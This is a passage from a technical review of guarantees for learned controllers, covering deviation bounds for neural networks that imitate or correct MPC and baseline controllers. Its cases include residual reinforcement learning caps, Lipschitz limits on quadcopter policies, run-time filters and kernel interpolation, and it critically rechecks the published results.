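The other case study is a Mars landing with the guidance law of the Apollo lunar module. The network has three hidden layers of 40 neurons, and the reference model is a linear fit to the nonlinear lander. The bounds are 9.9%, 19.9% and 15.8% for the three position coordinates and between 1.2% and 2.4% for the velocities. In 100 simulated landings, the lander started more than 8 km from its target in one horizontal direction and about 4 km in the other, and missed by up to 170 m in the first direction and 460 m in the second.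 One of the two landings plotted in detail failed although the lander stayed within the predicted band, so staying within a band this wide does not guarantee a safe landing.

Zenati and Aouf note two further restrictions. The method works in continuous time, so it does not account for the sampling and computing delays of a digital controller, and it requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU networks.

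### Finding a contraction rate for the whole region

All of these tubes require the baseline to correct errors throughout the region, and a baseline can be stable even when no useful rate or metric is known for it. Input limits are a common obstacle. At standstill, the hand-made drone controller commands more than the permitted 30 N once the drone is 6.7 m below its target. When two drones are both at full thrust, only drag reduces the difference in their speeds, and the gap in altitude grows. The metric found above therefore fails at full thrust. A state-dependent metric might still work, but its eigenvalues would probably spread further apart, which widens the tube. The quadrotor certificate avoids this problem by not limiting the inputs.

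Constraints can strengthen an MPC's error correction or destroy it. In the one-state example from the section on L₀, the closed loop multiplies gaps by 0.8 between −1.25 and 1.25. On each side of that range the next state is constant, either 1 or −1, so gaps there shrink to zero. So ρ is 0.8, and an input error of ε leads to a gap of at most 5ε as long as the MPC remains feasible. In the example of the robot that switches sides in front of a pole, two robots that start almost together on either side of the centre line soon move apart, and no metric with finite bounds can make that distance shrink.

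The usual stability proof for an MPC shows that each trajectory approaches the target, but not that any two trajectories approach each other at a known rate. The robust MPC of 2018 requires only that some feedback law would make nearby trajectories of the plant converge. The MPC uses that law's convergence rate to tighten its limits, and never has to apply the law along the plan. With a contraction factor of ρ per step, the tightening n steps ahead is proportional to 1 + ρ + … + ρⁿ⁻¹, which is why it levelled off over the reactor's 180 steps. A designer still has to find such a law and its metric, but the law can be simple, whereas the MPC's own closed loop depends on an optimisation at every state.

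## 2021 to 2026: Limits for policies trained to improve on the baseline

A network that learns to imitate its baseline normally gets closer to it as training goes on. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, so it moves the policy away from the baseline if a distant policy earns more reward. The designer therefore works out how much deviation the plant tolerates and sets that as the bound, and training may use any deviation up to it.

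For the scalar plant x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.2u with the baseline u = −2x, the budget for x between −1 and 1 is still 1.5. Training a policy to imitate the baseline also kept the sample error small, but when a policy is trained to improve on the baseline, something other than the training objective must keep it within the budget.

### Adding a correction of limited size

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), the applied input is the sum of a hand-engineered controller's output and a trained network's output. The network's output is therefore the deviation itself. The published algorithm does not limit it, but a designer can:

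π(x) = π₀(x) + c(x), with ‖c(x)‖ ≤ ε.

The deviation bound now holds at every state by construction. It does not depend on samples or on either Lipschitz constant, and it still holds after further training. But the baseline has to run alongside the network, so this design does not save the computing time of a slow MPC.

The simplest cap shortens any correction longer than ε to length ε. *Amortized Feedback Planning* (2026) notes that if the best policy stays within ε of the baseline, this cap never moves the learned policy's output further from the best policy's output. The cap limits the policy's values but not its derivatives, so a tube computed from ε remains valid, but a proof that relies on L_e needs separate evidence for L_e.

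*Cascaded Compositional Residual Learning for Complex Interactive Behaviors* (2022) warns that an unconstrained correction can dominate the policy and make a robot unstable, and adds penalties on the correction's size and weight to the training loss. These penalties are weaker than a cap because, like He and Nakamura's penalty on slopes, they do not guarantee a limit and therefore provide no ε.

*Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow* (2026) tested three caps on a learned correction added to an MPC, which steered a microrobot as it pushed a cell through fluid with changing flow. The caps were 5%, 15% and 30% of the robot's top speed. One policy was trained under each cap for 500,000 steps and tested over 20 episodes. With the 5% cap, the correction could not make up for the drift, and the robot often failed. The 15% cap gave the best overall performance.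 At 30%, tracking remained competitive, but the robot was less reliable and less efficient, which the study attributes to occasional over-correction.

Every policy that satisfies the 15% cap also satisfies the 30% cap, so the best policy under the 30% cap is at least as good as the best under the 15% cap. If the decline is real, it occurred because training did not find the best policy under the looser cap. With one training run per cap and 20 episodes each, a modest difference could also be due to chance. The study chose its cap based on performance. A cap derived from the plant's tolerance could be smaller, perhaps too small for the task.

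### Letting the cap shrink near the target

A fixed cap on the correction is stricter than necessary far from the target and too loose close to it. On the scalar plant, a correction of constant size 1 can hold the state 0.2 × 1/0.3 = 0.67 away from the target, although the baseline alone would bring it to zero.

*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) uses a cap that depends on the current tracking error. The scalar plant shows the idea. Suppose a disturbance moves the state by up to 0.06 per step. Then

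|x⁺| ≤ 0.7|x| + 0.2|c| + 0.06,

which is less than |x| whenever |c| < 1.5(|x| − 0.2). A cap slightly below this value lets the correction grow with distance and switches it off within 0.2 of the target. The state approaches that neighbourhood whatever the network outputs, because the inequality already assumes that the correction and the disturbance push in the same harmful direction.

The network has no influence within 0.2 of the target, however, so it cannot reduce the small error that the disturbance keeps causing there. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) also uses the safe controller alone in a small ball around the target. Its correction need not be zero at the edge of the ball, so the input can jump there.

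The baseline can itself be a learned policy. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) freezes a policy trained by reinforcement learning and adds a bounded correction that adapts when the plant changes. The bound limits how far the controller can depart from the frozen policy, whose own stability needs a separate proof.

### The largest slope that keeps the plant stable

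Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, limit the correction's slope instead of its size. Their policy is Kx + c(x), where c is a network that returns zero at the target. They look for the largest Lipschitz constant of c, L_e, that guarantees stability. On the scalar plant without a disturbance, each step multiplies the distance from the target by at most 0.7 + 0.2L_e, as before, so any L_e below 1.5 is safe. A stronger baseline allows a larger L_e. For example, u = −5.5x alone brings the plant to zero in one step, and with this baseline any L_e below 5 is safe.

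For a nonlinear plant, Talukder and Kumar split the closed loop into a linear part under K and a remainder containing the nonlinear terms, the uncertain parameters and the network's effect. They bound the slopes of this remainder over a region. They then use a semidefinite program to search for a Lyapunov function xᵀPx that decreases for every remainder within the bounds and every correction within the Lipschitz limit. The algorithm starts with a Lipschitz limit of zero and a region of size zero, then enlarges both step by step while adjusting K and P. It also returns an ellipse of starting states from which the plant stays within its safety limits and converges to the target.

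The proof uses the Lipschitz constant only to compare c(x) with c(0) = 0. It would also cover a controller that clips the network's output to L_e‖x‖, even if the network were much steeper elsewhere. Such clipping is the shrinking cap described earlier, but without a neighbourhood where the correction is switched off.

Their example has two states, two inputs and two parameters that vary by 5% and 10%. The algorithm returned a limit of 1.1 in the maximum norm, the last value in its 20-step schedule. The stability condition still held there, so a larger limit may be possible. During training, the software rescaled all the weights whenever the product of the layer norms exceeded 1.1. The trained network, which has five hidden neurons, had a product of 0.82. Its published weights give a slope of about 0.21 at the target, well below both the limit of 1.1 and the gain of K, which is 3.8.

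In 40 simulations, the median reward was 4.9% better than with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal linear feedback for the linearised plant. This is weak evidence of the network's contribution, because the published LQR gain is optimal for an input penalty ten times the one in the stated reward. With the stated penalty, the LQR gain would have diagonal entries of about −3.1 and −2.4, close to the −3.0 and −2.2 of the new K. The improvement may therefore come mostly from K.

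### A quadcopter network scaled to fit its limit

*Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (Gu and Kumar, 2024) applied the method to a simulated drone with 12 state variables and four motor thrusts as inputs. The baseline is a proportional-derivative controller, which reacts to the error and its rate of change. The actual thrust and torques may differ from the commanded ones by up to 5%. For positions within 1.89 m of the target and angles within 0.25 radians, the search returned a limit of 1.2613 on the network's Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm.

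Gu and Kumar's network, trained by reinforcement learning, had a Lipschitz constant of 3.1519 according to LipSDP. They do not say whether they avoided LipSDP's faulty variant. They lowered the constant to 1.2608 by multiplying the last layer's weights by 0.4. They argue that because this layer is linear, the scaling preserves the pattern of actions and the network's functional behaviour.

The scaling preserves the direction of the correction but not its size. If the layer's constant terms are scaled too, every output is 0.4 times its original value, so the four motors receive 60% less correction in the same proportions. The baseline's output stays the same, so the total input changes in both direction and size. On the scalar plant, if the trained correction is −x, the combined controller halves the state at each step and brings it below 1% of its initial value in 7 steps. With the scaled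 correction, the state is multiplied by 0.62 at each step and takes 10 steps to fall below 1%, compared with 13 for the baseline alone.

Scaling a trained network down to meet the limit does not generally give the best network within that limit, because training optimised the full correction. A policy trained under the limit could distribute its smaller corrections differently. Talukder and Kumar's training allows this because the network keeps learning after each rescaling.

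Gu and Kumar's simulations compare the baseline alone with the baseline plus the network. With the network, the drone approached a target 1.4 m away much faster. The simulations do not compare the scaled network with the original, so they cannot show how much the scaling reduced performance.

With the published baseline gains, not every correction within the limit of 1.2613 stabilises the drone. The baseline reduces the total thrust by only 0.1 N for each metre that the drone is above its target. A correction that adds 0.1 N per metre to each of the four motors has a Lipschitz constant of √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2, well below the limit. With this correction, the total thrust instead increases by 0.3 N per metre, which drives the drone away from the target.

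The theorem also assumes that parameter variations do not move the equilibrium. In the quadcopter model, 5% too much thrust makes a hovering drone rise, and under the baseline controller alone it would settle about 7 m above the target, far outside the certified region. Training redrew the thrust error at random at every time step, so the errors largely averaged out. The simulations may still describe typical behaviour, but the published stability certificate does not hold for this model.

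### Checking each input against stored transitions

A run-time filter leaves the learned policy unchanged and tests each input before applying it. In *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025) build such a filter from transitions verified during training. For each sampled state and disturbance, an MPC computes a range of safe inputs, and the learner chooses within it. The method assumes that the plant responds monotonically to the input, so that if both ends of the range are safe, every input between them is too. Each stored transition consists of a state x̄, an input ū and the safe next state x̄⁺.

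At a new state x, the filter works as follows:

1. It finds stored states near x.
2. It averages their inputs, giving closer states more weight, to obtain an input u.
3. It bounds the distance between the next state and each neighbour's x̄⁺.
4. It applies u if this distance is smaller than the distance from x̄⁺ to the edge of the safe set, for every neighbour and every state component. Otherwise it uses a fallback, such as a cautious default input or retraining at the current state.

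The bound follows from the plant equation. Let T be the time step, and let L_x and L_u be the Lipschitz constants of the state's rate of change with respect to state and input. Under the same disturbance,

‖x⁺ − x̄⁺‖ ≤ (1 + T L_x)‖x − x̄‖ + T L_u‖u − ū‖.

The inequality holds for any input u and contains neither L_π nor L₀, so it could test a neural network's output just as well as an average of stored inputs.

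The version the filter uses is less reliable. It estimates the constants at each step from very small perturbations, so they are not guaranteed upper bounds. It also checks each state component separately, using only the difference in that component. If two of the drones from the first section have the same altitude and thrust but speeds 1 m/s apart, their altitudes differ by 0.05 m after one step, while the component-wise formula gives zero. A valid formula would add the effects of all the other components. The filter also omits the difference between the stored disturbance and the real one, which the controller does not measure.

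Even a correct one-step bound would not prove lasting safety, because the next state must also have a safe input. In the robot and pole example, averaging 10° left and 10° right sends the robot straight ahead. One short step that way stays close to both verified next states, so the check can pass repeatedly until it is too late to turn. Safety then depends on the fallback, but a default input has no certificate of its own, and retraining may be too slow for a fast controller.

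Kostelac and colleagues tested the method on a simulated flexible aircraft wing with five states. A flap had to counteract five seconds of turbulence, followed by five seconds of recovery, with a new command every millisecond. These are averages over 1,000 runs, except that the last row gives median changes:

| Measure | MPC | Reinforcement learning alone | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest vertical displacement | 8.0 mm | 8.1 mm | 6.9 mm |
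| Time for displacement to settle | 2.47 s | 3.77 s | 2.02 s |
| Largest angle of attack | 2.28° | 2.18° | 1.73° |
| Time for angle of attack to settle | 0.83 s | 2.73 s | 0.98 s |
| Change in flap command per step, as share of maximum | 0.62% | 100% | 3.43% |

The combined method reduced the largest displacement by 14% and the largest angle of attack by 24% compared with the MPC, though it moved the flap more. Kostelac and colleagues do not report how often the filter rejected an input or how often the wing exceeded a limit, so the results support the controller's performance more than the filter's safety.

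The learner in this study is also a table of the value of each action in each state, trained by Q-learning. The deployed controller interpolates between stored inputs, much as the Torino group's controllers do. A neural network could behave quite differently between the stored states, and the wing results do not cover that case.

### When the previous policy is the baseline

Reinforcement learning changes a policy many times, and each version can serve as the baseline for the next. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* starts with a correction of zero, so the first policy equals the certified controller. It then projects each change in the network's weights to preserve safety.

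Changes to the controller can add up even when each update is limited. If every update may alter the input by 0.1, then 15 updates can reach the scalar plant's limit of 1.5. The designer must either measure every version against the original baseline or establish that each new version is safe before using it as a reference.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) renews the safety guarantee after each round of driving. In its main example, a car plans a path past a pedestrian who reacts to it. The car keeps a safety radius r around the pedestrian's predicted path, and recorded runs show how large r has to be for the current plan. A new plan changes how the pedestrian walks, so the old recordings no longer describe the situation exactly.

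A policy in this work is a fixed sequence of inputs, so its deviation from the previous policy is the largest difference Δ between inputs at the same time step. Suppose the car's next state is Lipschitz in its current state with constant a and in its input with constant b. The open-loop tube formula of 2018 then bounds the change in the car's trajectory over T steps by A_TΔ, where A_T = b(1 + a + … + aᵀ⁻¹).

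Let the pedestrian's next state have constants p, q and s with respect to the pedestrian's state, the car's state and the car's input. At each step, the change in the car's behaviour shifts the pedestrian by at most (qA_T + s)Δ, and earlier shifts grow by a factor of at most p. The pedestrian's trajectory therefore changes by at most

β_T Δ, with β_T = (qA_T + s)(1 + p + … + pᵀ⁻¹).

The new safety radius is the radius measured under the old plan plus β_TΔ. This definition is circular because the new plan depends on the new radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues resolve this by searching for a radius that is large enough for the plan it produces, or by assuming that the plan changes by at most L_U times the change in radius. Under that assumption, if κ = β_T L_U is below 1 and the measured radius m is no larger than the current radius r, the new radius is (m + κr)/(1 + κ).

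β_T grows exponentially with the horizon if p exceeds 1. For the published pedestrian model, with 50 steps and distances of at least 0.8 m between car and pedestrian, the formula gives about 190. Changing the car's velocity by 0.01 m/s would then add 1.9 m to the radius, while the radius in the experiment settled at 0.78 m. For smaller distances there is no finite constant, because the direction in which the pedestrian moves away jumps when the two positions coincide. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be too conservative even for moderate horizons, and suggest estimating β_T and L_U from data. This adds another probability of error and assumptions about how densely the data cover the relevant cases.

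The car experiment shows why the radius needs an extra term to allow for the policy change. Each round used 1,000 runs, and the radius was meant to contain at least 90% of the pedestrian's trajectories. The method met this target in every round. In a version that reused the last measured radius without the extra term, the share of trajectories within the radius dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the plans had stopped changing much.

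The guarantee holds with 95% confidence in each round. Over 20 rounds, the 5% risks can add up to 100%, so the guarantee provides no useful confidence for the whole sequence.

In a second experiment, a drone flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m, and the reward rose from 1.6 to 2.68. All four methods compared avoided every collision, so the experiment does not show that the allowance improves safety. The experiment used κ = 0.6, which meets the condition for the radius formula but exceeds the limit of 1/3 in the convergence proof. The drone's policy reacts to its current state instead of following a fixed sequence of inputs. Two successive policies therefore receive different states after the first step, and Δ must include the effect of those differences on the inputs. The designer cannot determine this effect from the policies before running them.

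## 2025 and 2026: Choosing the training data so that the bound holds in advance

When a network imitates an MPC, the designer can choose where to sample the MPC and how steep the network may become. In 2025, Alsmeier and colleagues used this freedom to turn the sampled-set bound into a design rule. The designer first fixes the deviation ε that a robust MPC can tolerate, then computes the MPC's input at enough states that every state lies within

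δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_π + L₀)

of a sample. If the trained network keeps to the planned ε_D and L_π, its deviation is at most ε everywhere on the set. The rule replaces the random test trajectories that Hertneck and colleagues needed after training.

### Training on slopes as well as inputs

The rule can require a very large number of samples. The designer cannot easily change ε or L₀, because they belong to the MPC, but training affects both ε_D and L_π. The 2025 paper tries to lower these two by also training the network on the MPC's slope at each sample, which it computes from the KKT conditions. The training minimises

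λ₁ × (mean squared input error) + λ₂ × (mean squared slope error) + λ₃ × (sum of the squared norms of the weight matrices),

with λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 3 and λ₃ = 0.05.

Alsmeier and colleagues tested this on the inverted pendulum from the first section. The angle could range from −2π to 2π and the speed from −1 to 1 radian per second. They computed the MPC's torque at 350 grid points and trained two networks, each with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, from the same initial weights. Each network then swung the pendulum up in a 4.5-second simulation.

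| Measure | Trained on inputs only | Trained with the full loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sample error, ε_D | 3.231 | 1.823 |
| Lipschitz constant, L_π | 384 | 208 |
| Largest deviation during the swing-up | 2.975 | 0.649 |
| Time steps that violated a constraint | 46.5% | 39.6% |
| Largest violation | 1.11 | 1.03 |

The full loss improved every measure, but the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from matching slopes. The penalty on the weights also lowers L_π, and the first network was trained without it.

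Both networks broke the state limits in at least 39% of the time steps. The design rule does not exclude this, because the MPC in this experiment was an ordinary one with no margin for input errors. The samples were also far too sparse. The box of permitted states has an area of 4π × 2 ≈ 25.1, and a disc of radius δ around each of 350 samples covers at most 350πδ². The discs can cover the box only if δ is at least √(8/350) ≈ 0.15. If the published constants refer to unscaled states, the guaranteed deviation for the better network is then at least

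1.823 + 208 × 0.15 ≈ 33,

even with L₀ = 0. The paper does not report L₀, so the true bound is higher still. Gravity's torque on the pendulum never exceeds 9.81, so a bound of 33 is useless.

For a tolerance of 5, and again ignoring L₀, the rule gives δ = 0.0046 for the first network and 0.0153 for the second, so the improved training would still reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of about eleven. The rule does not account for the matched slopes themselves, because it uses L_π + L₀ rather than L_e.

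### The procedure of October 2026

In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier and colleagues expanded the rule into a complete procedure:

1. Estimate the sample error ε_D that training can reach, for example by training a first network on a small data set.
2. Choose a tolerance ε above ε_D.
3. Design an MPC that is robust to input errors of up to ε and to any other disturbances.
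4. Set a limit on L_π and find an upper bound on L₀.
5. Estimate the invariant set of states from which the MPC can always find a plan.
6. Compute δ from the formula.
7. Cover the invariant set with samples at most δ from every state, and solve the MPC at each sample.
8. Train the network, then check that its actual ε_D and L_π are within the planned values. If not, adjust the training and repeat it.

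The published version of step 2 also allows ε to equal ε_D, but δ would then be zero and no finite number of samples would be enough.

Step 8 may fail. Alsmeier and colleagues prove that a network can match the MPC's inputs at any finite set of distinct samples to any desired accuracy. But the proof doesn't limit the network's slope or show that training will find such a network. If the limit on L_π is well below L₀, there may be no network within the limit that is accurate enough, for the reason given in the section on neural policies.

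### Baselines that are only locally Lipschitz

The 2025 rule assumes that one constant L₀ holds on the whole set. The 2026 version needs a constant only within each region where the MPC is well behaved, provided that a sample counts for a state only if it lies within δ of that state and in the same region, as described in the first section.

The condition matters little at a kink, but it is essential where the control law jumps. The procedure has no step that checks it, and a thin region can lie between the samples without containing any. The sample error offers a partial check. By the earlier argument about baselines that jump, a jump of size J with neighbouring samples on both sides satisfies

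J ≤ 2ε_D + 2(L_π + L₀)δ.

For the reactor below, the right-hand side is 0.083, about a sixth of the input range. Any larger jump with samples on both sides would have made the sample error higher than it was.

### A reactor with four states

The paper's main example is a simulated stirred tank in which substances A and B react to form C, C turns into D, and the plant removes D. The state is the four concentrations, each limited to 0.05–0.45 mol/L. The input is the concentration of A in the feed, between 1.00 and 1.50 mol/L.

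Alsmeier and colleagues set ε = 0.05, a tenth of the input range, and planned for a sample error of 0.01. They estimated L₀ as 3.1531 and limited L_π to 3.5 by weight projection. This gives

δ = (0.05 − 0.01)/(3.1531 + 3.5) = 0.0060.

Covering the estimated invariant set at this radius took 6,417,883 samples. The MPC takes 20.7 milliseconds on average to solve, so computing all the samples takes about 37 hours on one processor. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

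After training, the largest error at any sample was 0.0014, well below the planned 0.01. With this value the bound becomes

0.0014 + 6.653 × 0.0060 = 0.0414,

and 0.0400 of it, or 97%, comes from the Lipschitz term. More accurate training could lower the bound by at most 3%, so any substantial improvement must come from denser samples or smaller constants. Had the designers known the final sample error in advance, δ could have been 0.0073, and 2.9 million samples would have been enough.

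They then simulated 160 steps from each of 100 initial states that were not in the training data, some near the edge of the invariant set. The largest deviation was 0.00086, about one fiftieth of the bound, and neither controller violated a constraint. The network took 0.59 milliseconds on average to compute an input, about 35 times faster than the MPC. The MPC was already fast enough for this plant, where a new input is due only every 30 seconds, but the network could run on much cheaper hardware.

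The same samples would give a better guarantee without a network. If a controller returned the stored input of the nearest sample, as the Torino group's did, its error would be at most L₀δ = 0.019, less than half the network's bound. To guarantee 0.05, such a controller would need only about 130,000 samples, with a covering radius of 0.0159. However, the network is usually more accurate and is much smaller. It has about 2,300 parameters, whereas the 6.4 million stored inputs would take up about 26 megabytes. A designer can combine the network's accuracy with a tighter guarantee by clipping its output to the envelopes, but the stored inputs must then remain available at run time.

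### Proved and estimated quantities

The theorem is exact, but some of the numbers that went into it are estimates:

| Quantity | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| L_π | 3.4999 | Product of the layer norms, valid at every state |
| ε_D | 0.0014 | Largest error over all samples |
| L₀ | 3.1531 | Finite differences at 10,000 states |
| Lipschitz constants of the plant | 1.11 and 0.05 | Numerical estimates |
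| Invariant set | 60,626 grid points | Feasibility of the MPC on a grid with spacing 0.02 |

Finite differences can only underestimate L₀, but the training was accurate enough to leave some margin. With the measured ε_D and L_π, the bound stays below 0.05 as long as L₀ is at most 4.59, 45% above the estimate. The training data could also give a better estimate with almost no extra computation, because differences between neighbouring samples measure the slope at millions of places instead of 10,000. The paper does not report such an estimate.

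The invariant set is based on a grid of 21⁴ = 194,481 points. The group removed the points where the MPC had no strictly feasible solution, which left 60,626. The grid spacing is more than three times δ, and no proof covers the states between the points. If a trajectory left the sampled set, there might be no sample nearby and the bound would no longer apply. All 16,000 states in the simulations were inside the set.

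### The drone again

The paper's other example is the drone from the first section. It took 1,231,052 samples to cover the invariant set with the constants and covering radius given there. The final network had a sample error of 1.92 and an estimated Lipschitz constant of 23.2. Its largest deviation on 100 test trajectories was 1.35 N, below the 3 N tolerance.

Here the sample error makes up about two thirds of the bound, whereas it was the smaller part for the reactor. A first training run on about 21,000 states had already brought the sample error down to 1.99, so the much larger data set barely reduced it. If a larger network had reduced it to 0.2, the designer could have used a covering radius of 0.062 and about an eighth of the samples.

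For plans 29 steps ahead, the tightening described earlier removes 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the speed range. The same formula removes about 25% of each concentration range for the reactor, whose horizon is only 10 steps.

The drone's published settings also violate a condition of the safety proof. The proof reuses the old plan after each step and relies on a backup controller to bring the end of that plan back into the terminal set (see the section on the 2018 method). This set contains the states with V ≤ 100, where V is a weighted squared distance from the target. A thrust error of 3 N in one step shifts the end of the old plan by up to 0.22 m and 0.15 m/s, which can raise V from 100 to about 149. Because thrust affects altitude only after a delay, no controller can bring every state with V above about 114 back into the terminal set in one step. With these settings, the proof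 would allow an error of at most about 1 N.

The MPC may still find a different plan in such cases, and it kept all 100 simulated trajectories safe. The calculation shows only that the published proof does not cover a tolerance of 3 N. For the reactor example, the paper does not give the backup controller or the size of the larger set, so it is unclear whether the example meets the condition.

### How the number of samples grows

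The reactor needed millions of samples for only four states. To see how the number depends on the number of states, n, take a cube with sides of length R and a grid with spacing s. The point farthest from the grid is the centre of a cell, at a distance of s√n/2. A covering radius of δ therefore requires s = 2δ/√n, and the number of samples is

N = (R/s)ⁿ = (R√n/(2δ))ⁿ.

Halving δ multiplies N by 2ⁿ. With the reactor's values, R = 0.4 and δ = 0.0060, and its average solving time, the cost on one processor would be:

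| States | Samples for the full cube | Time to solve the MPC at all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,200 | 46 seconds |
| 3 | 190,000 | 66 minutes |
| 4 | 20 million | 4.7 days |
| 5 | 2.3 billion | 1.5 years |
| 6 | 290 billion | 190 years |

The table shows only the effect of n. A real plant with more states would also have different constants and slower MPC solutions. In four dimensions, a better arrangement of the samples would reduce their number by at most a factor of five, because covering the cube takes at least 4 million balls of radius δ.

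Smaller constants allow a larger δ, so Alsmeier and colleagues propose dividing the state space into parts, each with its own constants. A kernel-based method already divides the space in a similar way.

### Kernel interpolation

A kernel k(x, y) measures the similarity of two states. It equals 1 if they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Kernel interpolation replaces the network with a weighted sum of kernels centred at the samples,

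h(x) = w₁k(x, x₁) + … + w_N k(x, x_N),

and chooses the weights so that h matches the MPC exactly at every sample. Functions of this kind have a norm, whose square is the sum of w_i w_j k(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of samples. It is large for functions that vary a lot over short distances. The norm extends to a wider class of functions, the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). If the MPC law π₀ with a single input belongs to this space, then

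|π₀(x) − h(x)| ≤ P(x) √(‖π₀‖² − ‖h‖²),

where the double bars denote the RKHS norm. The factor P(x), called the power function, depends only on the kernel and the positions of the samples. It is zero at every sample and grows with distance from them. With a single sample c, it is √(1 − k(x, c)²).

The fit at the samples is exact, so this bound does not need ε_D. It also does not need L_π, and it needs the norm of the MPC law instead of L₀.

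In *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023) based the ALKIA-X algorithm on this bound. It divides the state space into cubes and samples each on a regular grid. If a cube would need too many samples to reach the tolerance ε, the algorithm splits it into smaller cubes, so steep parts of the control law get more samples than flat ones. To compute an input, the controller uses only the samples at the corners of the grid cell that contains the current state.

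They applied it to the two-state reactor of 2018 with the same error limit of 0.0051. The algorithm used 1.56 million samples and took 10.3 hours on eight processor cores, compared with about 500 hours for the network and its statistical test. It computed an input in 44 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds, though on different hardware. The largest error at 90,000 test states was 0.00246, about half the limit. This bound is much closer to the observed error than the one for the four-state reactor, although the plants differ.

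The number of samples the method needs also grows exponentially with the number of states. For a medical plasma device with three states, Tokmak and colleagues limited the memory for samples instead of enforcing a tolerance. The resulting controller followed the MPC closely in simulation, but had no guaranteed bound ε on its deviation.

#### Estimating the norm

A finite set of samples can only give a lower bound on the norm, as it does for L₀. ALKIA-X estimates the norm in each cube by extrapolation. It computes the norm of the interpolant on a coarse grid and on a grid twice as fine, then assumes that the growth will level off in a particular way. The reactor example has two states, so its grids have 25 and 81 points. If the norm rises from 10 to 11 between them, the estimate is about 10 × 1.1^2.25 = 12.4. A narrow spike between the 81 points would not affect the estimate.

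Tokmak and colleagues call this a heuristic that may sometimes fail, so their guarantee depends on the heuristic working. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) notes that the extrapolation has no statistical guarantee and describes Lipschitz constants as similarly hard to estimate.

The kernel assumption is also stricter than the Lipschitz assumption, because common kernels require smooth functions. MPC laws usually have kinks where a constraint becomes active. These kinks do not affect a Lipschitz bound much. With the kernel used in ALKIA-X, however, a two-state law with a kink along a line has an infinite norm, even though the extrapolation still returns a finite number.

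In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026), Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler base the extrapolation on theory. They prove that, for sufficiently smooth functions, the interpolation error in the RKHS norm shrinks as a power of the covering radius. Their first algorithm fits such a curve to the norms on several grids and extends it to a covering radius of zero, and their second estimates an upper bound. On one-dimensional test functions with known norms, the first estimate was sometimes slightly too low, while the second was too low only once, by about 0.002%. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that both algorithms are partly heuristic, because the theory describes the limit of infinitely many samples. The algorithms also need dense grids, which limits them to systems with few states.

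For the two-state reactor, the first algorithm gave a norm of 45.96. Wenzel and colleagues then interpolated the MPC from 50 random samples and found no violation of the resulting bound on a grid of 100 × 100 states. But hardly any grid point could have violated it, because the coolant flow only ranges from 0 to 2 and, by a rough calculation, the bound exceeds 2 everywhere except within about 0.0002 of a sample.

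#### Averaging stored inputs, and sampling only where the plant goes

*Explicit feedback synthesis for nonlinear robust model predictive control driven by quasi-interpolation* (Ganguly and Chatterjee, 2023) also starts from a chosen ε but avoids the RKHS norm. Its controller takes a weighted average of inputs stored on a regular grid, with weights from a smooth bump function.

Ganguly, Gupta and Chatterjee (2025), in *Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control*, apply the method to linear plants with disturbances. The main term of their error bound is proportional to L₀ times the grid spacing and does not contain L_π. The method can therefore use a coarser grid than a rule based on both constants would allow, but it still needs a valid L₀. They say the method is practical for systems with up to about five states.

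For more states, they propose ReLU networks and use a theorem that gives a sufficient network size for any ε. For n states, the theorem's networks are at least 3ⁿ⁺⁴n neurons wide, which is 1,458 neurons for two states and 26,244 for four. Ganguly and colleagues call these requirements prohibitive. The network for the four-state reactor had 32 neurons per layer, so practical networks can be far smaller than the theorem's, but their accuracy has to be checked after training.

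Another way to save samples is to cover only the states that the plant will reach. Rose, Schaub and Findeisen (2024), in *Safe and High-Performance Learning of Model Predictive Control using Kernel-Based Interpolation*, tried this on a pendulum that always starts close to hanging straight down. They simulated the MPC from 2,455 random starts, with random input errors of up to 0.5, to find the states the pendulum passes through. They then added samples one at a time where the interpolant performed worst.

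Six samples were enough. The deviation was below 0.2 at most states in the region that the plant reached, but rose to 1.8 elsewhere. The interpolant took 7.7 microseconds per input on average, compared with 28.8 milliseconds for the MPC.

This approach no longer guarantees the bound at every state. Rose and colleagues checked the finished controller on random trajectories, and their guarantee allows up to 1% of starts to fall outside the estimated ranges. The guarantee also depends on the pendulum starting where they assumed. The coverage rule could use the same idea if a designer could prove which states the plant can reach instead of estimating them from samples.
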